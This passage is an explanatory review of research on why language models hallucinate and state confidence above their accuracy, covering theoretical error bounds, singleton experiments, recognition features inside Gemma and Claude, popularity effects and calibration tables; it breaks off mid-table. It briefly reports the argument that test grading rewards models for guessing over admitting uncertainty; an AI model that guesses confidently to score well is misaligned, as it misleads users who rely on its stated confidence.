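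The table shows the results for 1,000 questions, assuming the model has memorised everything in the corpus and people ask about each birthday in proportion to how often the corpus mentions it. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the date it prints.

| Birthday asked for | Questions | Average confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 800 | 100% | 800 | 0 |
| Not in the corpus | 200 | 0.27% | 0.5 | 199.5 |
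| All | 1,000 | 80.05% | 800.5 | 199.5 |

The model gives a wrong date about 20% of the time, as the theory predicts. Yet its average confidence equals its accuracy, so its overconfidence is zero. The table assumes that people mostly ask about famous birthdays. If all 1,000 questions were about people missing from the corpus, the model would get only about three right, but its confidence would still match its accuracy.

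A reader who sees only one date can't tell that the model spread its probability over many, but asking again would help. If asked 100 times for a birthday it hadn't seen in training, such a model would usually give no date more than three times. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three answers are very little evidence, but they are what one would expect if the model was spreading its probability this way.

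### From judging answers to generating them

The 2025 paper derives the same minimum rate with a different argument, which also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both versions also argue that the way tests grade answers rewards guessing.

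The central idea is that generating valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also act as a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and invalid. Let *E* be the number of plausible errors and *V* the number of valid statements. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. Half of its test items are valid statements drawn from real text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

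$$\text{generation error}\;\ge\;2\times\text{classification error}-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's output and real text in the share of statements above the 1/*E* threshold.

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting an error.** The model gives this error a probability of more than 1/*E*, but the error makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the test. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.
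- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its output must also be below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of this, because there are only *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest must be errors.

For an unseen birthday, the classifier can do no better than chance. Suppose it accepts 100 of the 365 dates for some person. The training text contained no information about the true date, so the classifier has a 73% chance of rejecting it. The classifier also accepts 27% of the false dates on average. Since the test has equal numbers of valid and invalid items, the classifier's error rate is the average of these two percentages, or 50%. Any other number of accepted dates gives the same result.

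If unseen birthdays make up 20% of mentions, they therefore add 10 points to the classification error and at least about 20 points to the generation error. Replacing the missing mass with Turing's estimate gives the theorem for arbitrary facts. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\frac{S}{N}-\frac{2}{E_{\min}}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, *S*/*N* is the share of singletons, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays that number is 364.

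With 1,000 mentions, the third term is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and the 20% in the example is only an estimate. With a billion mentions and the same share of singletons, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9%, minus any miscalibration. The 2024 formula would give no guarantee for birthdays at this level of certainty, however large the corpus, because there are only 364 false dates for each true one, which would make its third term 300/364, or 0.82.

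The result applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. Kalai and colleagues explain why such models should be close to calibrated. If a model put too much or too little of its probability on the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. Training tends to make such simple improvements.

The theorem doesn't imply that every model must make errors. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. But it would predict text poorly, and it would not be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

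### Errors on questions that follow rules

Models also make mistakes on systematic questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They attribute this to a poor model rather than to missing information. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out and reliably finds one D.

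A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. It can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of ___ mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of ___ mind", because the two words before the gap are "out of" in both. A model that uses the whole sentence can choose "her" or "his" based on the subject. Some questions have answers that follow from rules but that no practical model can work out. For example, decrypting a message without the key may take impossibly long.

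Better training can remove many errors on reasoning questions, but no method can recover an arbitrary fact that was never in the training text. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained specially for reasoning did far better than a chat model of the same size on competition mathematics, but no better on SimpleQA.

### Experiments with singletons and deliberate miscalibration

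Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how singletons, miscalibration and false output are related. They started with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the share of singletons by changing how often facts were repeated. Each model was trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

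As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows for this smaller increase because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relation varied with the model and the data, so they treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effects. Bigram models are also a limited test of the theory. They can join the start of one true statement to the end of another, so some of their errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts.

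Miao and Kearns next trained two older families of language models, T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies that gave each person's name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. The share of singletons ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and wrote fewer false statements.

The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data. In the bigram models, counting about 6% of the statements one extra time halved the rate of false statements in some cases. Repeating every statement had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same. For the smallest T5 model, they used data with 28% singletons and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and false statements fell by about 40%.

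Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition shifts probability towards statements the model has learned well, leaving less for unseen ones. But the benefit depended on the type of model. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chat models, repeating examples late in training increased false statements. Repeating them early reduced false statements by 8–10%. Doing both had little or no effect on any of the models.

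The 40% reduction was also measured in text the T5 model wrote freely. When the researchers asked it for facts such as a named person's birthday, its accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition, whereas ordinary training kept improving accuracy. The method therefore seems to have changed which facts the model wrote about more than which facts it could recall. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and leave open whether repetition would make it harder to learn rules such as addition.

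### Why a wrong answer need not be a confident one

These theorems explain why a calibrated model makes errors of recall, but not why a model states high confidence in those errors. In the birthday example, a model that reported its probabilities accurately would give an exact date and add that it was 0.27% sure. Kalai and colleagues give "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of how unnatural such statements can sound.

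Real models behave differently on SimpleQA, where their confidence is often far above their accuracy. Missing facts could explain much of the low accuracy, but the high confidence must have another cause, because models stated low confidence on the unknowable questions in Confidence Bench, where they also lacked the facts. One possible cause is partial learning, where a model has read about a person but hasn't retained the fact in question. Another is post-training.

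## How familiarity with a subject raises confidence in an unknown answer

A model can have learned a lot about a subject and still lack a particular fact, such as the name of a famous physicist's first school. One explanation for confident errors is that the model's confidence depends on how familiar the physicist is rather than on whether it has learned the school's name. If so, the model should be more confident in its wrong answers about familiar subjects than in those about unfamiliar ones.

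Familiarity with a subject is a reasonable cue for confidence, because models tend to answer more questions correctly about well-known subjects. If a model has learned eight of ten facts about a physicist, it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 80% confidence on each of the ten questions. It would still look overconfident on a test like SimpleQA, which over-represents questions that models get wrong.

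People make a similar mistake. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that one knows an answer before recalling it. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and quickly decide, before each one, whether to recall the answer or calculate it. When the researchers kept the familiar numbers from a well-practised problem but changed the operation, people often chose to recall an answer they had never learned. In 2001, Asher Koriat and Ravit Levy-Sadot found that the feeling also depends on how much related information comes to mind, but mainly when the question is familiar enough to make people search their memory.

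This parallel suggests a hypothesis about models but is not evidence for it. Steyvers and Peters warn that people and models can look alike in how they judge their own knowledge and still differ in many ways. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting findings on whether models can judge their own knowledge well at all. But researchers can change one internal signal in a model and see how the answer changes, which they can't do with a person.

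### Internal features that mark known subjects

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of familiarity in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two open models from Google. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each one.
2. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.
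3. They broke down the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents them as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.
4. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.80.
5. They kept the features that separated known from unknown names well for all four types of subject.

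The features that best separated known from unknown subjects were in the middle layers. One known-subject feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-subject feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-subject features were also active more often, and the known-subject features less often, on the titles of 283 songs that came out after the models' training data ended.

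To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B responded to 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature made the model decline almost every question. Removing that feature's influence from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-subject feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

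Another test came closer to measuring confidence. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown subjects, and strengthening the known-subject feature slightly increased that preference. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature for known subjects shifted the model towards "No".

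The same recognition features that signal whether to answer also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, copy information about a subject from its name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduced that attention, even for names the model knew.

These experiments compared known subjects with unknown ones, so they show that recognising a subject influences whether a model answers, but not that it makes the model confident about a fact it doesn't know. Testing that would require comparing known and unknown facts about the same subject.

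### How recognition overrides a refusal

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a case in which familiarity with a subject raised a model's confidence in an answer it didn't know. The researchers traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, strengthen or suppress one another.

The first example used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When Claude had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. In the second case, sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These "can't answer" features receive input from features active in almost any conversation with a user, so declining appears to be the default. Features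 for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency to decline.

When a user asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

The researchers then changed the features directly. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

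The case most relevant to the hypothesis is a question about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Asked to name one of his papers, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features enough in the Karpathy question, Claude declined to answer. Familiarity with Karpathy's name seems to have helped lead Claude to guess a title.

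This evidence is causal, but it comes from a single question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They measured whether Claude answered, not how confident it said it was.

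Replications have not yet shown that the mechanism works the same way in newer models. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeated the steering with a different tool and extended it to Arabic, but used one of the original models. In Arabic, that model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked. This suggests that a recognition signal can operate even when the stored fact is wrong.

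### Popular subjects and popular answers

If familiarity raises confidence, models should be more confident in their wrong answers about popular subjects. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking six models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen, about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players.

One study measured the popularity of a subject or an answer by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on it, and the popularity of a subject-answer pair by how many Wikipedia articles mention both. It measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Of the three popularity measures, the popularity of the subject paired with the correct answer was most closely related to accuracy.

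The table shows how closely confidence in *wrong* answers followed each measure, for the three models that answered all three types of question. The figures are partial rank correlations, which hold the other two measures constant. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Questions | Model | Popularity of subject | Popularity of answer given | Pairing of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
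| Films | GPT-3.5 | +0.060 | −0.112 | +0.499 |
| | Llama 3 8B | +0.045 | +0.186 | +0.267 |
| | Qwen2-7B | +0.046 | +0.263 | +0.179 |
| Songs | GPT-3.5 | +0.011 | −0.014 | +0.656 |
| | Llama 3 8B | +0.105 | +0.012 | +0.458 |
| | Qwen2-7B | +0.084 | +0.105 | +0.140 |
| Basketball | GPT-3.5 | +0.161 | −0.100 | +0.040 |
| | Llama 3 8B | +0.158 | −0.016 | −0.102 |
| | Qwen2-7B | +0.168 | +0.099 | −0.024 |

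For films and songs, the subject's popularity had little relation to confidence in wrong answers. How often the subject and the answer appear together usually mattered much more. Models were surer of a wrong director whose name often appears alongside the film, which could happen if the model named the film's producer. The subject's popularity was the best predictor only for basketball, and the relation was weak. A player and a city rarely appear in the same article, so how often they appear together varied too little to predict confidence well.

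These results count against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which confidence depends on the subject alone, but they don't rule out an indirect effect. Popular films appear in more articles, so they have more chances to appear with any given name. If popularity raises confidence by creating more of these associations, holding the pairing constant hides that effect.

The correlations also don't show that popularity causes confidence. Ni and colleagues couldn't examine the models' training text, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in, and they did not vary how often a subject appeared in the training text.

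They also report that models tend to replace the right answer with a more popular one. This tendency was clearest for birthplaces. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, the median city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct city. Only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct, so it named the same cities repeatedly. For films, the typical pattern was the reverse. The median wrong director had pages in five languages, compared with 21 for the median correct director.

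Popularity carries information about correctness that the models' own confidence doesn't reflect. When Ni and colleagues used it to adjust confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Part of that improvement may have come just from lowering confidence in all answers, since the models were already overconfident.

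*Beyond Questions* (2026) tested newer models on 600 subjects, sorted into three levels of popularity. It measured recall (the share of known facts that a model produced) and precision (the share of its statements that were right). From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.472, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.622. This would be expected if familiarity made a model more likely to answer. But DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 0.374 to 0.480, and Llama 4 Scout showed no clear trend, so the pattern does not hold for all models.

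Models may also confuse facts more easily when the subject is popular. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the information that models retrieved internally for different questions about the same kind of subject, and found that it was more similar across questions when the subjects were popular. This similarity could help explain how a model retrieves a film's producer when asked for its director, but it doesn't prove that the model confused the two.

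### Partial memory and complete ignorance

A model that has never read about a subject has little to recognise, but one that has read about it may find it familiar even without remembering all the facts. The hypothesis therefore predicts more overconfidence from partial memory than from complete ignorance. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared models under several kinds of impairment, including smaller size, damaged memory and shortened reasoning, and also when they could consult evidence. Consistent with this prediction, partial or out-of-date memory produced much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answers based on evidence.

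The study also found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in overconfidence, depending on where their ability came from, so difficulty alone can't explain the differences. The result is causal in that the researchers changed the models' memory, but it doesn't show that familiarity caused the differences. A model with an out-of-date fact may be confident because it has learned that fact well. For example, a model that learned the name of a company's chief executive before she left would give her name with high confidence, even though the answer was no longer true.

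Kim and colleagues' test with paraphrased questions is another way to study partial memory. They split confident errors into two types. In a "semantic illusion", the model gives the right answer after at least one rewording or other change in how it is asked, so the fact must be at least partly accessible. In a "confabulation", the model never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt. For semantic illusions, the two main models they tested typically answered only about 13% and 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly.

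The first term comes from the Moses illusion in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. They miss the error because the question closely resembles a familiar story.

Confabulations show that a model can give a wrong answer without hedging even when it can't retrieve the fact at all. But Kim and colleagues can't tell whether such a fact was missing from the training text or was stored but couldn't be retrieved with any version of the question. They also did not sort the errors by how familiar the subject was. Doing so would more directly test the hypothesis, which predicts that models express doubt about unfamiliar subjects and confabulate about familiar ones.

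### The Rosenblatt award, with and without options

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives an example from SimpleQA. When asked who won the 2010 Rosenblatt award, a model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

Hinton is a plausible guess because Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network and Hinton is one of the most famous researchers in that field. Hinton also won this award, but in 2014. The model may have learned a true association between Hinton and the award and attached it to the wrong year. This would fit the finding that confidence follows the pairing of subject and answer. But the example alone can't show whether the model relied on that association, on Hinton's fame or on something else.

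Chhikara then tested whether seeing other possible answers would improve calibration. Six models answered every SimpleQA question, first in their own words and then by choosing from four options. The options were the right answer and three wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini.

ECE fell sharply for every model, which might suggest that seeing rival answers made the models more cautious. But accuracy rose by about as much as ECE fell. As with Zeng and colleagues' results, adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of each model's average confidence:

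| Model | Accuracy: own words → options | ECE: own words → options | Estimated confidence: own words → options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% → 44% | 0.810 → 0.361 | 86% → 80% |
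| Gemma 2 9B | 5% → 46% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 82% |

Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while estimated confidence fell by at most six points. The models declined some questions when they had to answer in their own words. If Chhikara excluded those questions from the ECE, confidence in that setting was up to about three points higher than the table shows. Even then, most of the improvement came from more correct answers.

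Guessing explains some of the gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o had guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have got about 51% right. It got 73%, so it must have recognised many right answers or ruled out weak options. Wrong options can also mislead. GPT-4o answered 137 questions correctly in its own words but got them wrong when it saw the options.

The options always included the right answer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of rival answers on confidence. A better test would ask a model for its confidence in its own answer, then show it several wrong alternatives and ask again. The model couldn't become more accurate by seeing the right answer, so a fall in overconfidence would be due to the alternatives.

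Multiple-choice options may help models judge what they know. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tested models that could either answer a question or delegate it. Several models that had failed to judge their factual knowledge on short-answer questions succeeded when the right answer was among the options. Recognising an answer seems to give these models more information about what they know than the question alone does.

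### High confidence in several answers at once

Researchers can also ask a model about each possible answer separately. If an award has only one winner, the probabilities the model gives the candidates should add up to no more than 100%. If it gives Hinton 80% and Sugeno 70%, at least one of those probabilities is too high.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested for overconfidence in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They had Qwen3-8B produce ten possible answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They then asked the model about each answer in a separate prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to that answer being correct. They added up these probabilities, giving less weight to answers that repeated or didn't contradict one another.

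The model's total confidence across candidate answers was higher on average for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. If the model recognised the limits of its knowledge, this total should be near 1 on questions it got right and near 0 on those it got wrong. If it held firm but false beliefs, the total should be similar in both cases. Many of the questions it got wrong did have totals near 0, so the model sometimes rejected every candidate. But on others it accepted several conflicting answers, which raised both the mean and the median. The same trend appeared on SimpleQA and in biographies.

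Their explanation is that models are suggestible, in that they become more willing to accept a claim when a prompt presents it. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might put 60% on his having been born in 1980 and also 60% on 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for this by dividing confidence in the chosen answer by the total:

$$\text{adjusted confidence}=\frac{\text{confidence in the chosen answer}}{\max(1,\ \text{total confidence over all candidates})}$$

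If two years each get 60%, the adjusted figure for each is 60/120, or 50%. If five years do, it is 60/300, or 20%. The full method averages this figure with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Compared with the best alternative method, it reduced expected calibration error by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA.

Suggestibility should be greatest when a model knows little about a subject, but the familiarity hypothesis predicts the most misplaced confidence when the model knows the subject well. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers used wrong answers as a sign of missing knowledge and didn't measure how familiar each subject was to the model. A model might accept several names for the Rosenblatt award because it knows nothing about the award or because it knows many neural-network researchers who would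 be plausible winners.

The two explanations also apply to different measures of confidence. Suggestibility arises when a prompt proposes an answer, so it can't explain why a model is confident before it has seen or produced one.

### Confidence that fits other models equally well

If a model could tell which facts it had retained, its confidence should predict its own success better than another model's. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then compared its yes-or-no reply with its actual result. The six question sets covered general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

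The models largely agreed about which factual questions looked hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said they couldn't answer it. To test whether each model also knew its own abilities, Moran and Whiting examined pairs of models that disagreed about whether they could answer a question. If Claude and Gemini both know their own abilities, for example, Claude should do better on the questions that only Claude says it can answer, and Gemini should do better on those that only Gemini says it can answer.

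On the general-knowledge set, differences in confidence between Claude and Gemini were barely related to differences in their performance, with a correlation of only 0.037. Even this small relation disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall. The researchers conclude that Claude's confidence describes Gemini's performance about as well as it describes Claude's.

They also compared a model's own judgement with the average judgement of all the models. On the general-knowledge set, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.731 when it assessed itself 20 times, and the group's was 0.751. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.622 and 0.750. This comparison is weaker evidence than the pairs, because averaging over many models removes random error that remains in any one model's judgement.

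If familiarity determined confidence, different models should show similar confidence on the same questions. They learn from much of the same public text, so they should find the same people and films familiar, even if each has retained different facts. But Moran and Whiting did not measure familiarity, and other features of a question could also explain the shared confidence. The researchers suggest that models may judge a question's difficulty by its length, vocabulary and apparent complexity.

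The models' shared estimate of difficulty was also only moderately accurate. On the general-knowledge set, its correlation with actual difficulty was 0.591, but this fell to 0.230 after removing questions on which nearly all the models agreed. The shared estimate was therefore least useful for questions where the models differed, which is also where information about what a particular model can recall would help most.

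### Evidence against familiarity as the only cause

Some results suggest that confidence depends on more than recognising a subject. All large models are trained on a great deal of text about Madrid, but they stated low confidence when asked for the colour of a particular kiosk there. They may have recognised that the kiosk itself was unfamiliar, or that nobody could be expected to know its colour.

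Models also contain signals of uncertainty beyond whether they know the subject. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that was active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. They tested it only on questions the model had chosen to answer, where it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* identified internal signals related to how uncertain a model was between possible answers. A model may therefore have some information that it lacks a fact even after it recognises the subject.

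Familiarity may have little influence on stated confidence in some models. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten models on five datasets and found that, before special training, their stated confidence was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Models get more right about popular subjects, so if familiarity strongly affected stated confidence, that confidence should have had some relation to accuracy. This is compatible with the evidence from Claude, since familiarity could affect whether a model answers without affecting the percentage it states afterwards.

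A direct test would combine the methods of these studies. Researchers could train a model on invented biographies, describing some people in many documents and others in only one. They could leave the same fact, such as a birthplace, out of every biography and then ask for it. If familiarity causes overconfidence, the model should state higher confidence in its guesses about the people described in many documents, and weakening the known-subject features should reduce that confidence. Accuracy would be equally low for both groups because every birthplace would be missing, so a difference in difficulty could not explain the result.

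### Familiar-looking reasoning questions

Familiarity could also cause overconfidence on reasoning questions. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant trying to win a car picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. If the doors were transparent and the contestant could see the car behind the chosen door, the contestant should stay. A model that recognised the original puzzle might still recommend switching, with high confidence. Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment shows that people can make this kind of mistake even with questions they could work out.

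Tentative evidence suggests a similar effect in models. *entity recognition as a selective modulator*, a forum post about Llama 3.1, describes public-health questions about Mary Mallon, the cook known as "Typhoid Mary", whom New York authorities quarantined in the early 1900s. Her name moved isolation and quarantine to the top of the model's list of recommended actions, regardless of the laboratory results in the question. The author suggests that the model may have been answering a different question from the one in the prompt. However, this evidence comes from one name and one model, and it concerns the model's recommendations rather than its confidence.

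Before starting on a reasoning problem, models also seem to form an estimate of whether it is solvable. Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, read this estimate from a model's activations on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. It often failed to match the model's ability to solve the problem. They did not test whether the estimate depended on how familiar the problem looked. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of a well-known puzzle, one that changes only the names and one that changes the answer, and comparing the model's confidence in each.

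Familiarity may mislead models on both recall and reasoning questions, but the mistake should be easier to correct on reasoning questions. The prompt says the doors are transparent, so a model that works through the puzzle step by step may take this into account.

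## What a model learns about its answer by working it out

Working through a question can give a model evidence about whether its answer is right, and calculating usually gives more of this evidence than recalling a fact does. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which gives 408. It can check this by subtracting 17 from 17 × 25 = 425, which also gives 408. If it had written 17 × 4 = 58, the first method would have given 398, and the two results would have disagreed. A derivation can also stall or contradict itself, as when a logic puzzle seems to leave no possible culprit.

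Suppose someone asks where an obscure Austrian footballer was born, and the model recalls Graz. It can check that Graz is in Austria, but that doesn't rule out Linz, Salzburg or hundreds of smaller towns. Recalling the town again relies on the same memory, so it doesn't test whether that memory is right.

As a rough illustration, suppose a model does each sum by two methods that are each right 80% of the time, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that two wrong results match one time in ten. When the results agree, the answer is right about 99% of the time. When they disagree, the first answer is right about 45% of the time. A model that had given every answer 80% confidence could now separate its safe answers from its doubtful ones, which would raise its AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.89. Its average confidence would still be 80%, so checking doesn't have to lower confidence overall. But if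 the model had started at 95% confidence, the checks would show that this was too high, because two methods with 95% accuracy would disagree on about one sum in ten, and these disagree on more than one in three.

Models can check some facts too. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tracked a model's confidence as it worked towards the answer "Cleisthenes", the name of an Athenian statesman. Confidence rose when the model recalled that he had also created the Council of 500. It fell when the model considered Pericles, then rose again when the model rejected him because he came later. The model knew other facts connected to this answer, but a model may know nothing connected to the footballer's birthplace.

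If this account is right, a model's confidence should become more informative after it attempts a question, and more so for reasoning questions than for recall questions.

### Confidence before and after answering

Kale measured the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they answered. To measure it beforehand, he showed them only the question and told them not to solve it.

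| Model | Questions | ECE: before → after | AUROC: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| | Logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| | Logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Claude's results on mathematics fit the prediction best. Before Claude answered, its confidence was no better than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, but afterwards its AUROC was 0.791. On trivia, its AUROC rose by only 0.047, which is within the margins of error.

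GPT-5.4's AUROC doesn't follow this pattern. It rose by 0.032 on mathematics, 0.011 on logic and 0.039 on trivia, so attempting a reasoning question helped the model rank right answers above wrong ones no more than attempting a trivia question did. Its ECE on logic fell sharply, but since its AUROC there hardly moved, the model probably lowered its confidence on right and wrong answers alike.

Claude's calibration on logic got worse after it answered, but this result is doubtful. The limit on output length may have left Claude judging unfinished solutions. Also, if the nine-dataset study's post-answer figure of 0.27 were used, Claude's calibration would have improved.

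Only three of the twelve changes in the table are large enough that the margins of error don't overlap: the rise in Claude's AUROC on mathematics, the rise in its ECE on logic and the fall in GPT-5.4's ECE on logic. Only the first is a clear improvement in ranking, though requiring no overlap is a strict standard because both measurements used the same questions.

The 200 wrong answers that two annotators sorted by type provide another test. If working out an answer exposes bad reasoning but not false memories, confidence should fall further after a failure of reasoning than after a fabricated fact. Kale found no significant difference between error types in how much confidence changed. Confidence in fabrications, which were confident answers by definition, averaged 84% before the attempt and 76% after it. Confidence was lowest for failures of reasoning, both before and after the attempt,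 with knowledge gaps in between. The models therefore seemed to detect some of the difficulty of a reasoning question before they began, and the attempt added little to this.

### How alternatives reduce overconfidence

Reasoning can also improve calibration on recall questions. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with the chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through the question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Two of the six question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA (unambiguous questions from real web searches), tested mainly knowledge. Reasoning should add little accuracy on these, so better calibration there can't come just from getting more answers right.

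| Chat model → reasoning model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
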